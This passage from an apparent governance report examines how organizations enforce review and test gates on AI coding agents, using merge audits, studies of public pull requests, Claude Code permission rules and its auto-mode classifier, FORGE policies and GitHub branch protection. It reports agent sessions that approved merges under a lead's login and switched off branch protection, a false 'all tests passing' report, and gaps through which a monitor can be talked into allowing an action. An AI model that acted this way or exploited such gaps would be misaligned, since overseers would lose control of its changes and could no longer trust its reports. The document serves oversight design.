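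### Failed tests logged as passed

The test also finds merges where another program reported the wrong result. On 1 October, during urgent security work, Bashi AI had switched off enforcement, so the agents' merge script was the only safeguard against merging code that had failed its tests. The script was supposed to wait for the required check. After a failed job was rerun, the script read the pull request's combined status, a summary of several results, and treated everything as passed. It merged four pull requests, and the team's change log recorded all four as tested.

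But GitHub's detailed records show that the required check had failed before the merge for three of the four changes, and had not started for the fourth. The failures came from a date-dependent test that was also failing on the main branch that day, so the four changes may have been harmless. However, the script would have merged a change with a serious fault in the same way. The team has since changed the script to look up the required check on the exact commit, as Manji's test does.

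A genuine pass can also be weak evidence. Just after the study period, a Bashi AI engineer reviewed an agent's pull request whose tests had passed on the platform. When the engineer ran the tests locally, one failed in three of five runs. The team fixed the problem before merging, but the core gate property would have held without the fix.

The tests in a check can also change. On 7 October, Bashi AI split its check into several jobs and kept the old name for a final job that waits for the others. The next day, it added a security test that runs only after the merge and isn't required for merging. A record that the check passed doesn't show which of these tests ran.

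The weakness is greater if a pull request changes the test procedure itself. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) point out that a pass then gives no independent assurance, because the change has altered the workflow that is supposed to verify it. For example, an agent that removes a failing test from the workflow gets a pass on the exact revision before the merge, so the calculation does not detect the problem.

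### Results at Bashi AI

Manji applied the test to all merges except those of the automated dependency updater.

| Period | Merges | Approval of the merged revision | Passing check on the merged revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |

In the first period, the tests had nearly always passed before the merge, but 264 merges had no approval from another account and 22 had approval only for an earlier revision. A team that monitored only its test results would have seen 97 per cent compliance. None of these merges broke the company's rule, because the rule was not yet in force.

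The 18 failures in the second period are the 17 merges that broke the rule and one merge into an unprotected stack branch. Four of the 18 are the merges that the script had wrongly logged as tested.

From 3 October onward, all 263 merges into the main branch had the core gate property. This was as expected, since branch protection enforced the same two conditions there, and the calculation confirms that the protection worked. The only failures were six of the seven merges into stack branches. The overall rate of 98 per cent is less informative because it combines the protected branch with the stack branches, so Manji recommends reporting results separately for each branch.

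He ran the calculation only once, on his own company's records. An engineer who repeated the calculation would provide stronger evidence, as he acknowledges.

### What else an organization has to record

All 71 merges that relied on an agent's approval in the lead's name pass the test, because the approval came from a different account than the author's. A more elaborate test on the same fields would not catch them either, because none of those fields records which person or session decided to accept the change.

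Manji lists the questions he expects an auditor to ask, the GitHub fields that help answer them, and the other records a team should keep.

| Auditor's question | GitHub fields | Missing from the fields | Additional record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | Reviewing account, `state`, `submitted_at` | Whether a person or an agent decided, and whether a session submitted the approval | Separate identities for agents, and the session and decision behind each approval |
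| Was the approved version the one merged? | The review's `commit_id`, compared with the pull request's last commit | Whether the approval covered a whole change built from a stack | The destination branch of every merge, and an approval of the final combined revision |
| Did the required tests pass first? | The check's `head_sha`, `started_at`, `completed_at` and `conclusion` | What the check contained at the time | The list of jobs in the check for each period, and the run that a merge script relied on |
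| Did anything bypass the process? | Current branch protection settings | Earlier settings, and merges into unprotected branches | Every change to the settings with its time and reason, and test results for each branch |
| Who merged it? | `merged_by`, `merged_at` | Whether a person, a script or an agent acted, and on whose instruction | The session or script, and its instruction |

Most of these additional records are useful only if the team creates them when the changes happen. A company that starts collecting evidence when the auditor arrives may be too late to recover it for the period being audited.

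The decision record is the hardest to produce. If an agent writes in its review that the lead approved the change, or includes a session number, the auditor has no evidence beyond the agent's own statement. Manji argues that a decision record is useful as evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use, such as an approval from an account that no agent can access. He had not yet set up such an account when he wrote the study.

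If an audit covers only production releases, as Manji expects, it will leave out the six merges in the stack. A team that wants to know how its agents behave therefore has to examine more merges than its auditor does.

### Unreviewed merges in public repositories

Researchers who study many organizations can see only the public part of these records. Much of their evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests that coding agents helped create, and from popular repositories in mid-2025. The agents have changed considerably since then.

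*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted how many pull requests in that dataset had a recorded review and examined who took part. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) added human pull requests from the same repositories and looked for any comment or review by someone other than the author. Soualhi and Suleiman applied a similar criterion to merges that changed both an application and its deployment infrastructure, such as the files that control automated tests. They used AIDev and a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M.

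*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) identified the accounts that merged pull requests. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined test results for pull requests in which the same developer assigned the agent its task and merged its work.

| Study | Pull requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 by agents, merged or not | No recorded review: 61.4%. No visible human participation: 84.0% |
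| Gao and colleagues | 19,263 merged, opened from people's accounts with an agent's help | No comment or review by another person: 79.0% |
| | 4,751 merged, opened from bot accounts | Same measure: 1.7% |
| | 140,042 merged, opened by people with no recorded agent | Same measure: 19.8% |
| Soualhi and Suleiman | 687 (AIDev) and 80 (MOSAIC-3M) merged, by agents, changing application and infrastructure | No comment or review by another person: 43.1% and 56.2% |
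| | 79 merged, by people, with the same kind of change | Same measure: 19.0% |
| Chung and Hassan | 29,585 closed, involving agents | Merged by an automation account with no recorded review: 21 |
| Cynthia and colleagues | 5,319 merged by peripheral developers and 1,018 by core developers | No checks run: 19.1% and 11.2%. Failed checks: 20.0% and 16.5% |

The results range from under 2 to 84 per cent partly because the studies count different things. Duma and colleagues include pull requests that nobody merged, and they count a pull request without comments as unreviewed even though someone may have approved it silently. A silent approval satisfies a merge gate, so some of these pull requests could pass Manji's test. The results for human work also differ. Duma and colleagues found no visible human participation in the review of 69.2 per cent of human pull requests, while Gao and colleagues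 found no response from another person in 19.8 per cent of merged human pull requests.

The account that opens a pull request also makes a large difference to whether the change appears to have been reviewed. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a fix, reads the result, comments on it and merges it. Her comment counts as feedback from another person if the agent opened the pull request from its own bot account, but as the author's own comment if the agent used hers, though she may have read the code equally carefully in either case. This probably explains much of the gap between 1.7 and 79.0 per cent in Gao and colleagues' results.

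### Are agents' changes reviewed less than people's?

The evidence is mixed. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones in the same repositories, and found no visible human participation in 69.9 per cent of the agent pull requests and 69.2 per cent of the human ones. The high rates for agents in the full dataset therefore depend heavily on which repositories use them. When people did comment on agents' work, about a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 per cent on human work.

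Soualhi and Suleiman compared 2,232 merged pull requests from outside contributors, who have no formal association with the project. People who had not written the change reviewed 82.7 per cent of the human pull requests and 63.6 per cent of the agents'. After adjustment for the size of the change, whether it included tests and how popular the repository was, the odds of review were 63.7 per cent lower for agents. Odds are the ratio of reviewed to unreviewed changes, and before adjustment they were about 4.8 to 1 for people and 1.7 to 1 for agents. The difference in the probability of review was smaller, about 23 per cent lower for agents before adjustment.

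This comparison excludes the most obvious innocent explanation, that project owners were merging their own agents' work. It could still miss cases where an owner started an agent whose bot account has no formal association with the project. The changes may also have differed in difficulty or risk, which the adjustment doesn't cover. An outside contributor without write access can't merge anything alone, so someone with access, or an automated rule they had set up, must have accepted each change. The result is therefore good evidence that agents' changes receive less recorded review in this group, but weaker evidence that nobody considered them.

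The results for infrastructure are less consistent. The comparison paired each change to both application and infrastructure with a similar change to the application alone, by the same agent. In AIDev, 43.1 per cent of the changes that included infrastructure were merged without a response from another person, against 47.2 per cent of the application-only changes. In MOSAIC-3M, the shares were 56.2 and 42.5 per cent, though with only 80 pairs this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of these changes touched the automated test or deployment workflows, which would ideally get more review.

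### Why these figures are not bypass rates

A merge without review is a bypass only if the project required a review, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it did. Chung and Hassan note that GitHub shows a repository's branch protection rules only to people with administrative access. Many owners of public projects allow themselves to merge without asking anyone. If such an owner merges an agent's correction to a help page, the merge counts as unreviewed in these studies, but the owner hasn't skipped any procedure.

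The figures on failed checks have the same problem. Cynthia and colleagues classified the most active fifth of developers as core and the rest as peripheral. In Microsoft's Fluent UI project, a peripheral developer asked the agent Copilot to move some interface tests to a new system. Copilot at one point wrongly reported that all tests were passing. After several more attempts, the developer accepted the work with two integration checks still failing. If the project didn't require those checks, the developer was free to accept it. If it did, the developer made the exception, since Copilot had only proposed the change.

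Their measure also counts a pull request as failed if any check ended with a result other than success, including "skipped". The published shares for success, failure and no checks total only 82 per cent for peripheral developers and 79 per cent for core developers, so the exact rates are uncertain. The finding that core developers more often waited for passing tests is more useful than either percentage.

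Reviewers often read a change without leaving a record. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand. They found no recorded reason for 33.1 per cent, although someone had presumably decided to reject most of these and the study had tried to exclude pull requests without human comments. Of 364 merged pull requests, 288 showed neither a round of feedback nor a correction by a reviewer. The record would look the same if a maintainer had read a good change and merged it without comment.

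The studies can also miss bypasses. Chung and Hassan found 54 merges by automation accounts, 33 of them after a completed human review. They treat the other 21, or 0.07 per cent of all the pull requests, as an upper limit on merges that an agent decided alone, because an owner's automatic merge rule would look the same. But they classify an account as human unless GitHub labels it a bot or its name contains a word such as "bot" or "copilot", so every merge that Bashi AI's sessions made through the lead's account would count as human. The limit therefore applies only to agents that merge under a recognizable automation account.

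The public rates overstate agent bypass where owners allowed unreviewed merges or read the code without commenting, and understate it where agents approved or merged under people's names. Nobody can tell from public data which error is larger. Calculating the actual bypass rate would require the rule that applied to each branch at the time, the session behind each action and a record of who decided. Usually only the organization that owns the repository can supply this information.

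## Permissions in the agent's own software

Records can show that a change skipped approval only after it has taken effect. To block such a change beforehand, an organization can turn its written procedure into rules that the agent's software applies before each tool call (the model's request to run a command, edit a file or contact a service). The software carries out the call only if the rules allow it.

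The table lists six ways of doing this, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order isn't strict, because a deny rule is more certain than a second model's judgment for the commands the rule covers.

| Mechanism | What it reads | What it returns | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an instruction file | Whatever the model has in its context | Nothing that stops an action | The model may lose the text or not follow it |
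| Allow, ask and deny rules | The tool's name and the text of the command | Run, ask the user, or block | Facts that are not in the command |
| A script that runs before an action | The proposed call, and any records the script looks up | Run, ask, or block | Mistakes in the script or the records |
| Settings that only administrators can change | The same as the rules they contain | The same answers, which users can't remove | Programs that the settings don't govern |
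| A second model | The user's messages, most tool calls and the instruction file | Allow or block | Misreading what the user authorized |
| A formal policy over the session's history | Recorded events and how they depend on each other | Allow or deny, with a reason | Missing events or a mistaken policy |

Claude Code offers all of these except the formal policy. The details below describe it as of late September 2026.

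### Instruction files and permission rules

The easiest way to give an agent a procedure is to write "get approval before merging" in CLAUDE.md, the file that Claude Code loads at the start of a session. Plain text can cover situations that nobody could list in advance, but nothing enforces it if the model ignores it. Most of the 45 standing corrections at Bashi AI had this weakness. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the second model that reviews the agent's actions also reads CLAUDE.md, so the text now influences both models.

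A permission rule in Claude Code pairs a pattern with an action. For example, the pattern `Bash(git push *)` matches shell commands that push code. An allow rule lets a matching command run without asking the user, an ask rule requires the user's approval first, and a deny rule blocks the command. Anthropic says deny rules apply in every permission mode, including the one that turns off almost all other checks. Ask rules also apply in that mode. If nobody is present to give approval, as in an automated test run, a call that needs it does not run.

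These rules apply in the same way however long the session has lasted and whatever justification the agent offers. But approved and unapproved merges use the same command, so a rule can't allow one and block the other. The organization has to allow all merges, ask about all of them or block them all.

Users also tend to write allow rules that are too broad. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules permitted almost anything, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code suspends the broadest rules while a second model reviews actions.

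### Scripts and administrators' settings

Claude Code can run a script, called a hook, before a tool call. The script receives the proposed call and, as an ordinary program, can also look up facts that the command doesn't contain. Before a merge, it could query GitHub to find out whether another account has approved the exact revision and whether the required check has passed. Each new merge would then have to pass the test that Manji applied to past merges.

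*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype hook built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro. The hook sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine ones, about 90 per cent of the total. It sent sensitive actions to the chat service Slack for a person to review. Zhou dropped the project when Claude Code gained a similar function.

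The protection a script provides depends on its conditions and the records it checks. Manji's test alone would still have let through the 71 merges that agents approved in the lead's name. Claude Code does not let a script's approval alone authorize deleting certain critical locations, such as the user's home folder.

Rules stored in files are reliable only if the agent can't freely edit those files. Claude Code therefore protects its own settings folder and several files that control automated checks. In manual mode it asks the user before changing them, and in auto mode it refers the change to the second model.

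Administrators can also distribute managed settings, which developers can add to but not remove. These settings can contain deny rules, turn off the second model's reviews, or turn off the mode without checks. Claude Code ignores any instructions to the second model in a project's own settings files, so a repository's settings can't create exceptions.

Managed settings determine who can change a rule, but they don't add to the information used to apply it. Developers' own entries for the second model are combined with the organization's, and a developer's exception can override one of the organization's softer blocks. Anthropic therefore recommends a managed deny rule for any action that must never happen. These settings apply only to Claude Code, so the organization still needs separate rules on the code host.

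### A second model that judges the action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode by default since August 2026. With a few exceptions, each call goes through the following steps:

1. If an allow, ask or deny rule matches the call, Claude Code applies it.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, apart from the protected ones.
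3. The classifier reviews everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent learns that it was refused and can look for an acceptable alternative.

The classifier sees the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if the classifier saw the explanations, an agent could persuade it with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". Leaving out tool results keeps hostile text in files and web pages from reaching the classifier.

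The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks each call and tends to block uncertain ones. The second reconsiders only the blocked calls, with longer reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent, and the two stages together 0.4 per cent. Adding the second stage also raised the share of bad actions missed, from 6.6 to 17 per cent on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

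With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 per cent, and Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. This matters for approvals because developers often say things that sound like permission, such as "Get the fix live before lunch", which could pass for consent to a merge.

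*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, largely because the classifier doesn't review file edits in the working folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can inspect them later through version control. That reasoning holds only if someone reviews the edits before they reach the main branch.

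If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended session there is nobody to ask, so the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar mode, Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would leave its restricted environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the mode does not guarantee security.

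### Why auto mode permits a push but blocks a merge

Auto mode's defaults for pushes have become more permissive. Before version 2.1.203 of Claude Code, the classifier blocked every direct push to the default branch (usually main). From that version it allowed routine pushes there, and since version 2.1.211 it has allowed pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in. Since version 2.1.195, however, it has blocked the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

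By default, the shop's agent is allowed to push the new retry limit straight to the main branch but not to merge an unapproved pull request containing the same line, even though both actions put unreviewed code on that branch. This may be because the two actions give the classifier different evidence. Many small teams choose to push to the main branch, and nothing in the command shows that a review was necessary. An open pull request without an approval suggests that somebody expected a review.

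Under the default for pushes, the classifier still blocks force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history, and pushes that would expose secrets. It also judges pushes to non-default branches separately if they have names such as `production`. This doesn't protect the shop's main branch, even though that branch deploys automatically. Anthropic points out that the repository's own branch protection still applies, and for a team that requires review, that protection stops the push.

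The block on merges is also limited because the classifier can't see tool results. It presumably can't read a list of approvals the agent has retrieved from GitHub. Anthropic confirms that the classifier similarly can't tell whether a repository is public unless it learns this from the user's message or another source it can read. An organization can supply such facts through a script that attaches a note for the classifier to a tool result.

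The merge rule also appears to be a soft block, which a user can override by specifically requesting that exact action. The only built-in hard block that Anthropic lists covers sending data outside the organization. The default therefore does more to protect users from an agent acting on its own initiative than to enforce a procedure that requires someone else's approval. An organization that needs to enforce such a procedure can add its own hard block, written in ordinary prose, or a deny rule.

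By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from deploying to production, changing production feature switches, disabling automated checks, or removing tests that guard security. Anthropic's examples of such tests cover access control and input validation but not double charges, so the shop should explicitly protect its payment test.

### Adding a human checkpoint

An organization that wants a person to see certain actions before they run can add ask rules for them and leave auto mode on for everything else. The first two rules below, for pushes and new pull requests, are Anthropic's example. The third applies the same pattern to merges.

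```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": [
      "Bash(git push *)",
      "Bash(gh pr create *)",
      "Bash(gh pr merge *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the classifier, so the classifier can't approve the action instead of the user.

A developer can also say "don't push until I review" during the session. The classifier then blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, and the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding that the review has happened. But Claude Code doesn't store the restriction as a rule, so it can disappear if compaction removes the message, much as the instruction to wait did in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment. Anthropic recommends an ask or deny rule for any restriction that must last.

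As with Kiro's requests for authorization, the question goes to the person running the session, so her answer doesn't replace a colleague's approval.

Some engineers add checkpoints only for some kinds of work. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding, according to Vorwerck, but when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request, he switches to a mode that asks his permission and checks each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. These examples come from an article that Anthropic published about its customers, so they may not be typical.

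### How well people review permission prompts

A checkpoint helps only if the person reads the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives more direct evidence.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. They compared the answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands. The published totals imply the full breakdown:

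| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11.0%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The testers also became less careful over time. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

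The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and its article doesn't give the rate at which the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment. Most importantly for procedures, the commands were obviously dangerous, whereas an unapproved merge can look routine. The experiment is good evidence that frequent prompts are a weak safeguard, but it doesn't compare the classifier with a colleague who reviews a finished change.

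Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, with another model grading the harm. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users could generally choose their mode, so different kinds of work could explain part of the gap.

An organization should therefore reserve ask rules for the few actions where a person's answer matters, because 50 routine questions would make the important one easier to miss. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

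### A formal policy over the session's history

Many procedures depend on the order of events. A test that passed before the last edit doesn't cover that edit, but a rule that checks only the next command can't account for when the test ran. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FORGE, a monitor that runs outside the model.

FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event, together with the earlier events it may depend on. Before an action runs, FORGE checks these records against a policy written in Datalog, a language originally developed for database queries. A Datalog rule has a conclusion to the left of the sign `:-` and conditions to the right, and the conclusion holds if all the conditions do. If one rule denies an action and another allows it, FORGE denies it. The same facts always produce the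 same decision.

In one example, the agent in the code editor VS Code may not push code until a security scan has covered every recent edit. The scan is a static analysis, which looks for vulnerabilities in source code without running it. The policy consists of four rules:

| Line of the policy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `SastPassed(id) :-` | An event counts as a passed scan if: |
| `CurrentDepends(id),` | the action now under review depends on it, |
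| `ToolResult(id, fn, _),` | it is the result of a tool named `fn`, |
| `str_contains(fn, "sast_scan"),` | that name identifies the security scanner, |
| `SentMessage(id, msg),` | the result contains a message, |
| `str_contains(msg.contents, "PASS").` | and the message includes the word "PASS". |
| `CoveredBySast(e) :-` | An event counts as covered if: |
| `RecentEdit(e, _, _),` | it is a recent edit, |
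| `SastPassed(s),` | there is a passed scan, |
| `DependsOn(s, e).` | and that scan depends on the edit, so it came afterwards. |
| `UncoveredBySast(e) :-` | An event counts as uncovered if: |
| `RecentEdit(e, _, _),` | it is a recent edit |
| `not CoveredBySast(e).` | and no passed scan covers it. |
| `Deny(a) :- IsPush(a), UncoveredBySast(_).` | Deny an action if it is a push and any edit is uncovered. |

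Suppose the agent changes the retry limit from 3 to 5 and runs the scan, which passes. The agent then rewrites an error message and tries to push. FORGE blocks the push because the scan covered only the first edit. Once another scan passes with both edits in place, this policy no longer blocks the push.

In Palumbo and colleagues' demonstration, an agent added a search function with a database vulnerability that the ordinary tests didn't catch. FORGE blocked the push and returned an instruction to run the scan, which found the fault. The agent corrected the code, passed the scan, and pushed after a further scan for leaked secrets. A pass means only that the scanner found nothing. The demonstration has no measured success rate, and the measured results come from other tasks.

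| Task and measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service: tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service: tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Drug-safety research: unauthorized database requests in 15 runs | 40 | 0 |
| Drug-safety research: correct answers | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| AgentDojo, a test with planted malicious instructions: successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
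| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed without an attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The customer-service results are averages across three models, which had the written policy in their instructions both with and without FORGE. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those runs. A refusal with a clear reason can therefore help an agent finish correctly. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's airline score fell slightly, and the AgentDojo results show that a strict policy can also prevent a good deal of legitimate work.

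The drug-safety task most closely resembles an approval procedure. Each agent session had to obtain approval through a registration tool before it could query a US Food and Drug Administration database. However, FORGE's refusal message told the agent to keep calling the tool until it received approval. The result shows that FORGE can enforce the order of steps, but it does not show that anyone considered the requests.

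FORGE took a median of under a millisecond to make each decision in the customer-service tests. Refusals and retries added more time. In the detailed results for the drug-safety task, the time per run rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, or 13 per cent, although the paper's summary gives an increase of about 20 per cent.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. They do not guarantee that the policy matches what the organization meant. A language model can translate a written procedure into Datalog, but it may omit or distort a requirement, so someone has to check that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text.

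### The retry limit as a set of permissions

The shop could encode its procedure for the payment service as follows.

| Action | Permission | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and the change ticket | Allow | Default for files, allow rule for the ticket system |
| Change the limit on a separate branch and run the tests | Allow | Default for edits, allow rule for the test command |
| Push that branch and open a pull request | Ask | Ask rules |
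| Push to the main branch | Deny | Deny rule in managed settings |
| Submit an approval | Deny | Deny rule in managed settings |
| Merge the pull request | Allow only after the ticket's authorization, a colleague's approval of the exact revision and a passing check | Script or formal policy |
| Change branch protection or disable a required check | Deny | Deny rule in managed settings |
| Change the limit through the live configuration console | Deny | Deny rule in managed settings |
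| Decide to accept the risk of double charges | Cannot be expressed | A person's decision |

The table has no exception for emergencies, so its deny rules would still block the agent. The engineer on duty would make an emergency change herself and record it, and the agent could help her prepare the change.

The last row differs because accepting a risk is not a tool call, but a policy can require evidence that someone has accepted it. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' examples, FORGE withholds information about an unreleased product from a client until a vice-president's approval appears among the recorded events. The shop could likewise hold the merge until the manager has approved the ticket, preferably through an account that no agent can use. The software could then confirm that she approved the ticket before the merge, but not that she had considered the risk of customers paying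 twice.

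## Permissions on the code platform

Rules in the agent's own software work only if that software recognizes the action. A local rule against `git push` would probably have missed the accident the Karakun developer described, because the agent's command only ran a test, and the push came from a script the test loaded. GitHub, however, received an ordinary push and could have refused it.

A rule on the server applies to every request the server receives, even if the agent has lost an instruction or used a tool that nobody thought to restrict. The agent can't change the rule by editing a file on the developer's machine. It also can't get an exception by giving reasons, because GitHub checks for approvals and test results instead.

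But Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, warns its customers that GitHub can't distinguish an agent using a person's account from that person. An agent with an administrator's login can therefore switch the rule off, as Bashi AI's sessions did. It may not need to, since GitHub's branch protection doesn't apply to administrators by default, as Farrag and Saber note.

### A configuration for the payment service

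Charlie Labs recommends that every team set up its repository so that agents can't merge code without a person's approval. Manji proposes a longer list of measures with the same aim. Bashi AI had not tried most of them when Manji wrote, and neither source reports measured results, so the argument for this configuration is based on how GitHub's rules work. The configuration for the shop's payment service has seven parts.

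| Part | The shop's setting | Form of bypass it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The agent has its own account and no access to anyone else's login | None alone, but it exposes self-supplied approvals |
| Agent's rights | The agent can open and update pull requests, and the main branch accepts changes only through a pull request with a passing payment test | Omitted steps, such as a direct push or an untested merge |
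| Code-owner approval | Someone on a list that contains only people must approve | Self-supplied approvals |
| Approval of the latest push | Someone other than the last pusher must approve the final revision | Self-supplied approvals of code added late |
| Protection settings | Only named people can change the rules, and no agent is exempt | Checks disabled through the settings |
| Intermediate branches | The same rules apply wherever the shop needs evidence for a merge | Uncovered routes inside the repository |
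| Deployment | A named person approves each release to production | Uncovered routes that deploy through GitHub without passing the main branch |

### The agent's identity and rights

The shop registers the agent as a GitHub App with its own name and permissions, and removes developers' tokens from every machine where the agent runs. Manji cites another project that gave its agent this kind of separate identity in October 2026, after finding the same problem as Bashi AI.

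The agent needs permission to push to its own branches and to open and update pull requests. GitHub restricts its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, more tightly. According to GitHub, Copilot can push to only one branch, can't run Git commands directly, and can't mark its draft pull requests as ready for review.

On GitHub, however, an identity that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, as Manji points out. The shop's agent could therefore approve a developer's change or another agent's. Since the shop can't separate these permissions, its merge rules have to exclude the agent's approvals.

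Giving the agent its own identity can also let a developer approve changes she asked it to make. While the agent works through her account, GitHub treats its changes as hers and doesn't let her approve them. Once the agent opens pull requests under its own name, she is no longer the author, so her approval can count as a second party's.

GitHub has closed this gap for Copilot. If a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who requested a Copilot pull request doesn't count, so someone else must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. For other agents, the shop can require two approvals from its list of people, so that at least one comes from someone who didn't request the work.

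The merge rules must also name the payment test as a required check, because otherwise a pull request can merge even when the test has failed. GitHub publishes a recipe for merging dependency updates automatically and advises teams to combine it with required checks. Mikhalev (2026), who maintains more than 100 public repositories with the help of agents, reports in *AI Agent Governance* that he ran the recipe's command in a test repository where a check had failed but was not required. The pull request merged two seconds later. When he made the check required and tried again with a new pull request, the command waited.

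### Approvals that only people can give

A code owner is a person or team responsible for particular files. A repository lists its code owners in a file called CODEOWNERS, and the shop's could look like this:

```
# .github/CODEOWNERS
*            @shop/reviewers
/payments/   @shop/payment-leads
```

The first line makes a general team the owner of every file, and the second makes a smaller team the owner of the payment code. Both teams contain only people. With GitHub's "Require review from Code Owners" setting on, the agent can still comment on a pull request or approve it, but GitHub blocks the merge until an owner approves.

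When a file has several code owners, approval from any one of them is enough. An agent could therefore satisfy the rule without human review if its account belonged to an owning team or if it had access to an owner's login. At Bashi AI, requiring code owner approval would not have stopped the 71 merges approved by agents if the lead had been a code owner and the agents had kept his login.

The general team also owns the CODEOWNERS file and the files that define the tests, so an agent needs a person's approval to add itself to the list or remove a test. The person may still approve the change without noticing that it removes a test.

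An approval should also cover the final code. The shop sets GitHub to dismiss approvals when new commits arrive and to require that someone other than the pusher approve the latest push. The second setting prevents the problem @iso described at Mercari, where someone could add code to a colleague's pull request and then approve it.

GitHub has closed some related gaps. A user could once merge a pull request locally, add unreviewed changes to the merge, and push the result to a protected branch. GitHub now rejects the push unless its contents match the merge that GitHub generates. GitHub also used to combine approvals from separate pull requests if the pull requests pointed to the same commit and had the same target branch. An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

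Manji had not tested whether GitHub's latest-push rule requires someone else's approval after a push that only brings a branch up to date with the main branch. Scripts at Bashi AI often made such updates before merging, so the lead's account was sometimes the last to push.

### Settings, exemptions and intermediate branches

The shop gives administrative rights to two people and never lets an agent run under their logins. It also applies the rules to administrators, so that an administrator in a hurry can't accidentally bypass the rules when merging code.

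A ruleset, GitHub's newer form of branch protection, can have a bypass list of people, teams or apps that don't have to follow it. Anyone reviewing a repository's protection needs to read this list as well as the rules, because even a strict approval requirement doesn't apply to an agent on the list.

Sometimes an agent can't work without an exemption from a rule. For example, some organizations accept commits only from certain authors, which can prevent Copilot from creating or updating pull requests. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub suggests adding Copilot to the ruleset's bypass list. If the same ruleset also requires approval, the exemption could let Copilot skip that too. Organizations should therefore put the commit-author rule in its own ruleset and exempt the agent only from that one.

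Rulesets can apply to any branch whose name matches a pattern, so they can also protect branches below the main one. At Bashi AI, this would have stopped the quick merge of the eight-part stack after its first step and required six more rounds of tests and approvals, one after another.

That is a lot of work if the team will review the combined change anyway. Charlie Labs suggests protecting the main branch and any release branches that need it. The shop could also protect a stack's working branches when each part needs its own evidence, for example because different specialists approve different parts.

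### Approval before deployment

Approving code and deploying it are separate decisions. On Friday afternoon, a reviewer may approve a change that allows five retries, while the manager prefers to deploy it on Monday, when someone can watch the first payments.

GitHub calls a deployment destination such as production an environment, and a team can name reviewers who must approve each deployment to it. GitHub's documentation explains how to stop administrators from bypassing these reviewers, and Farrag and Saber infer from this that administrators can bypass them by default. The team should block this bypass too.

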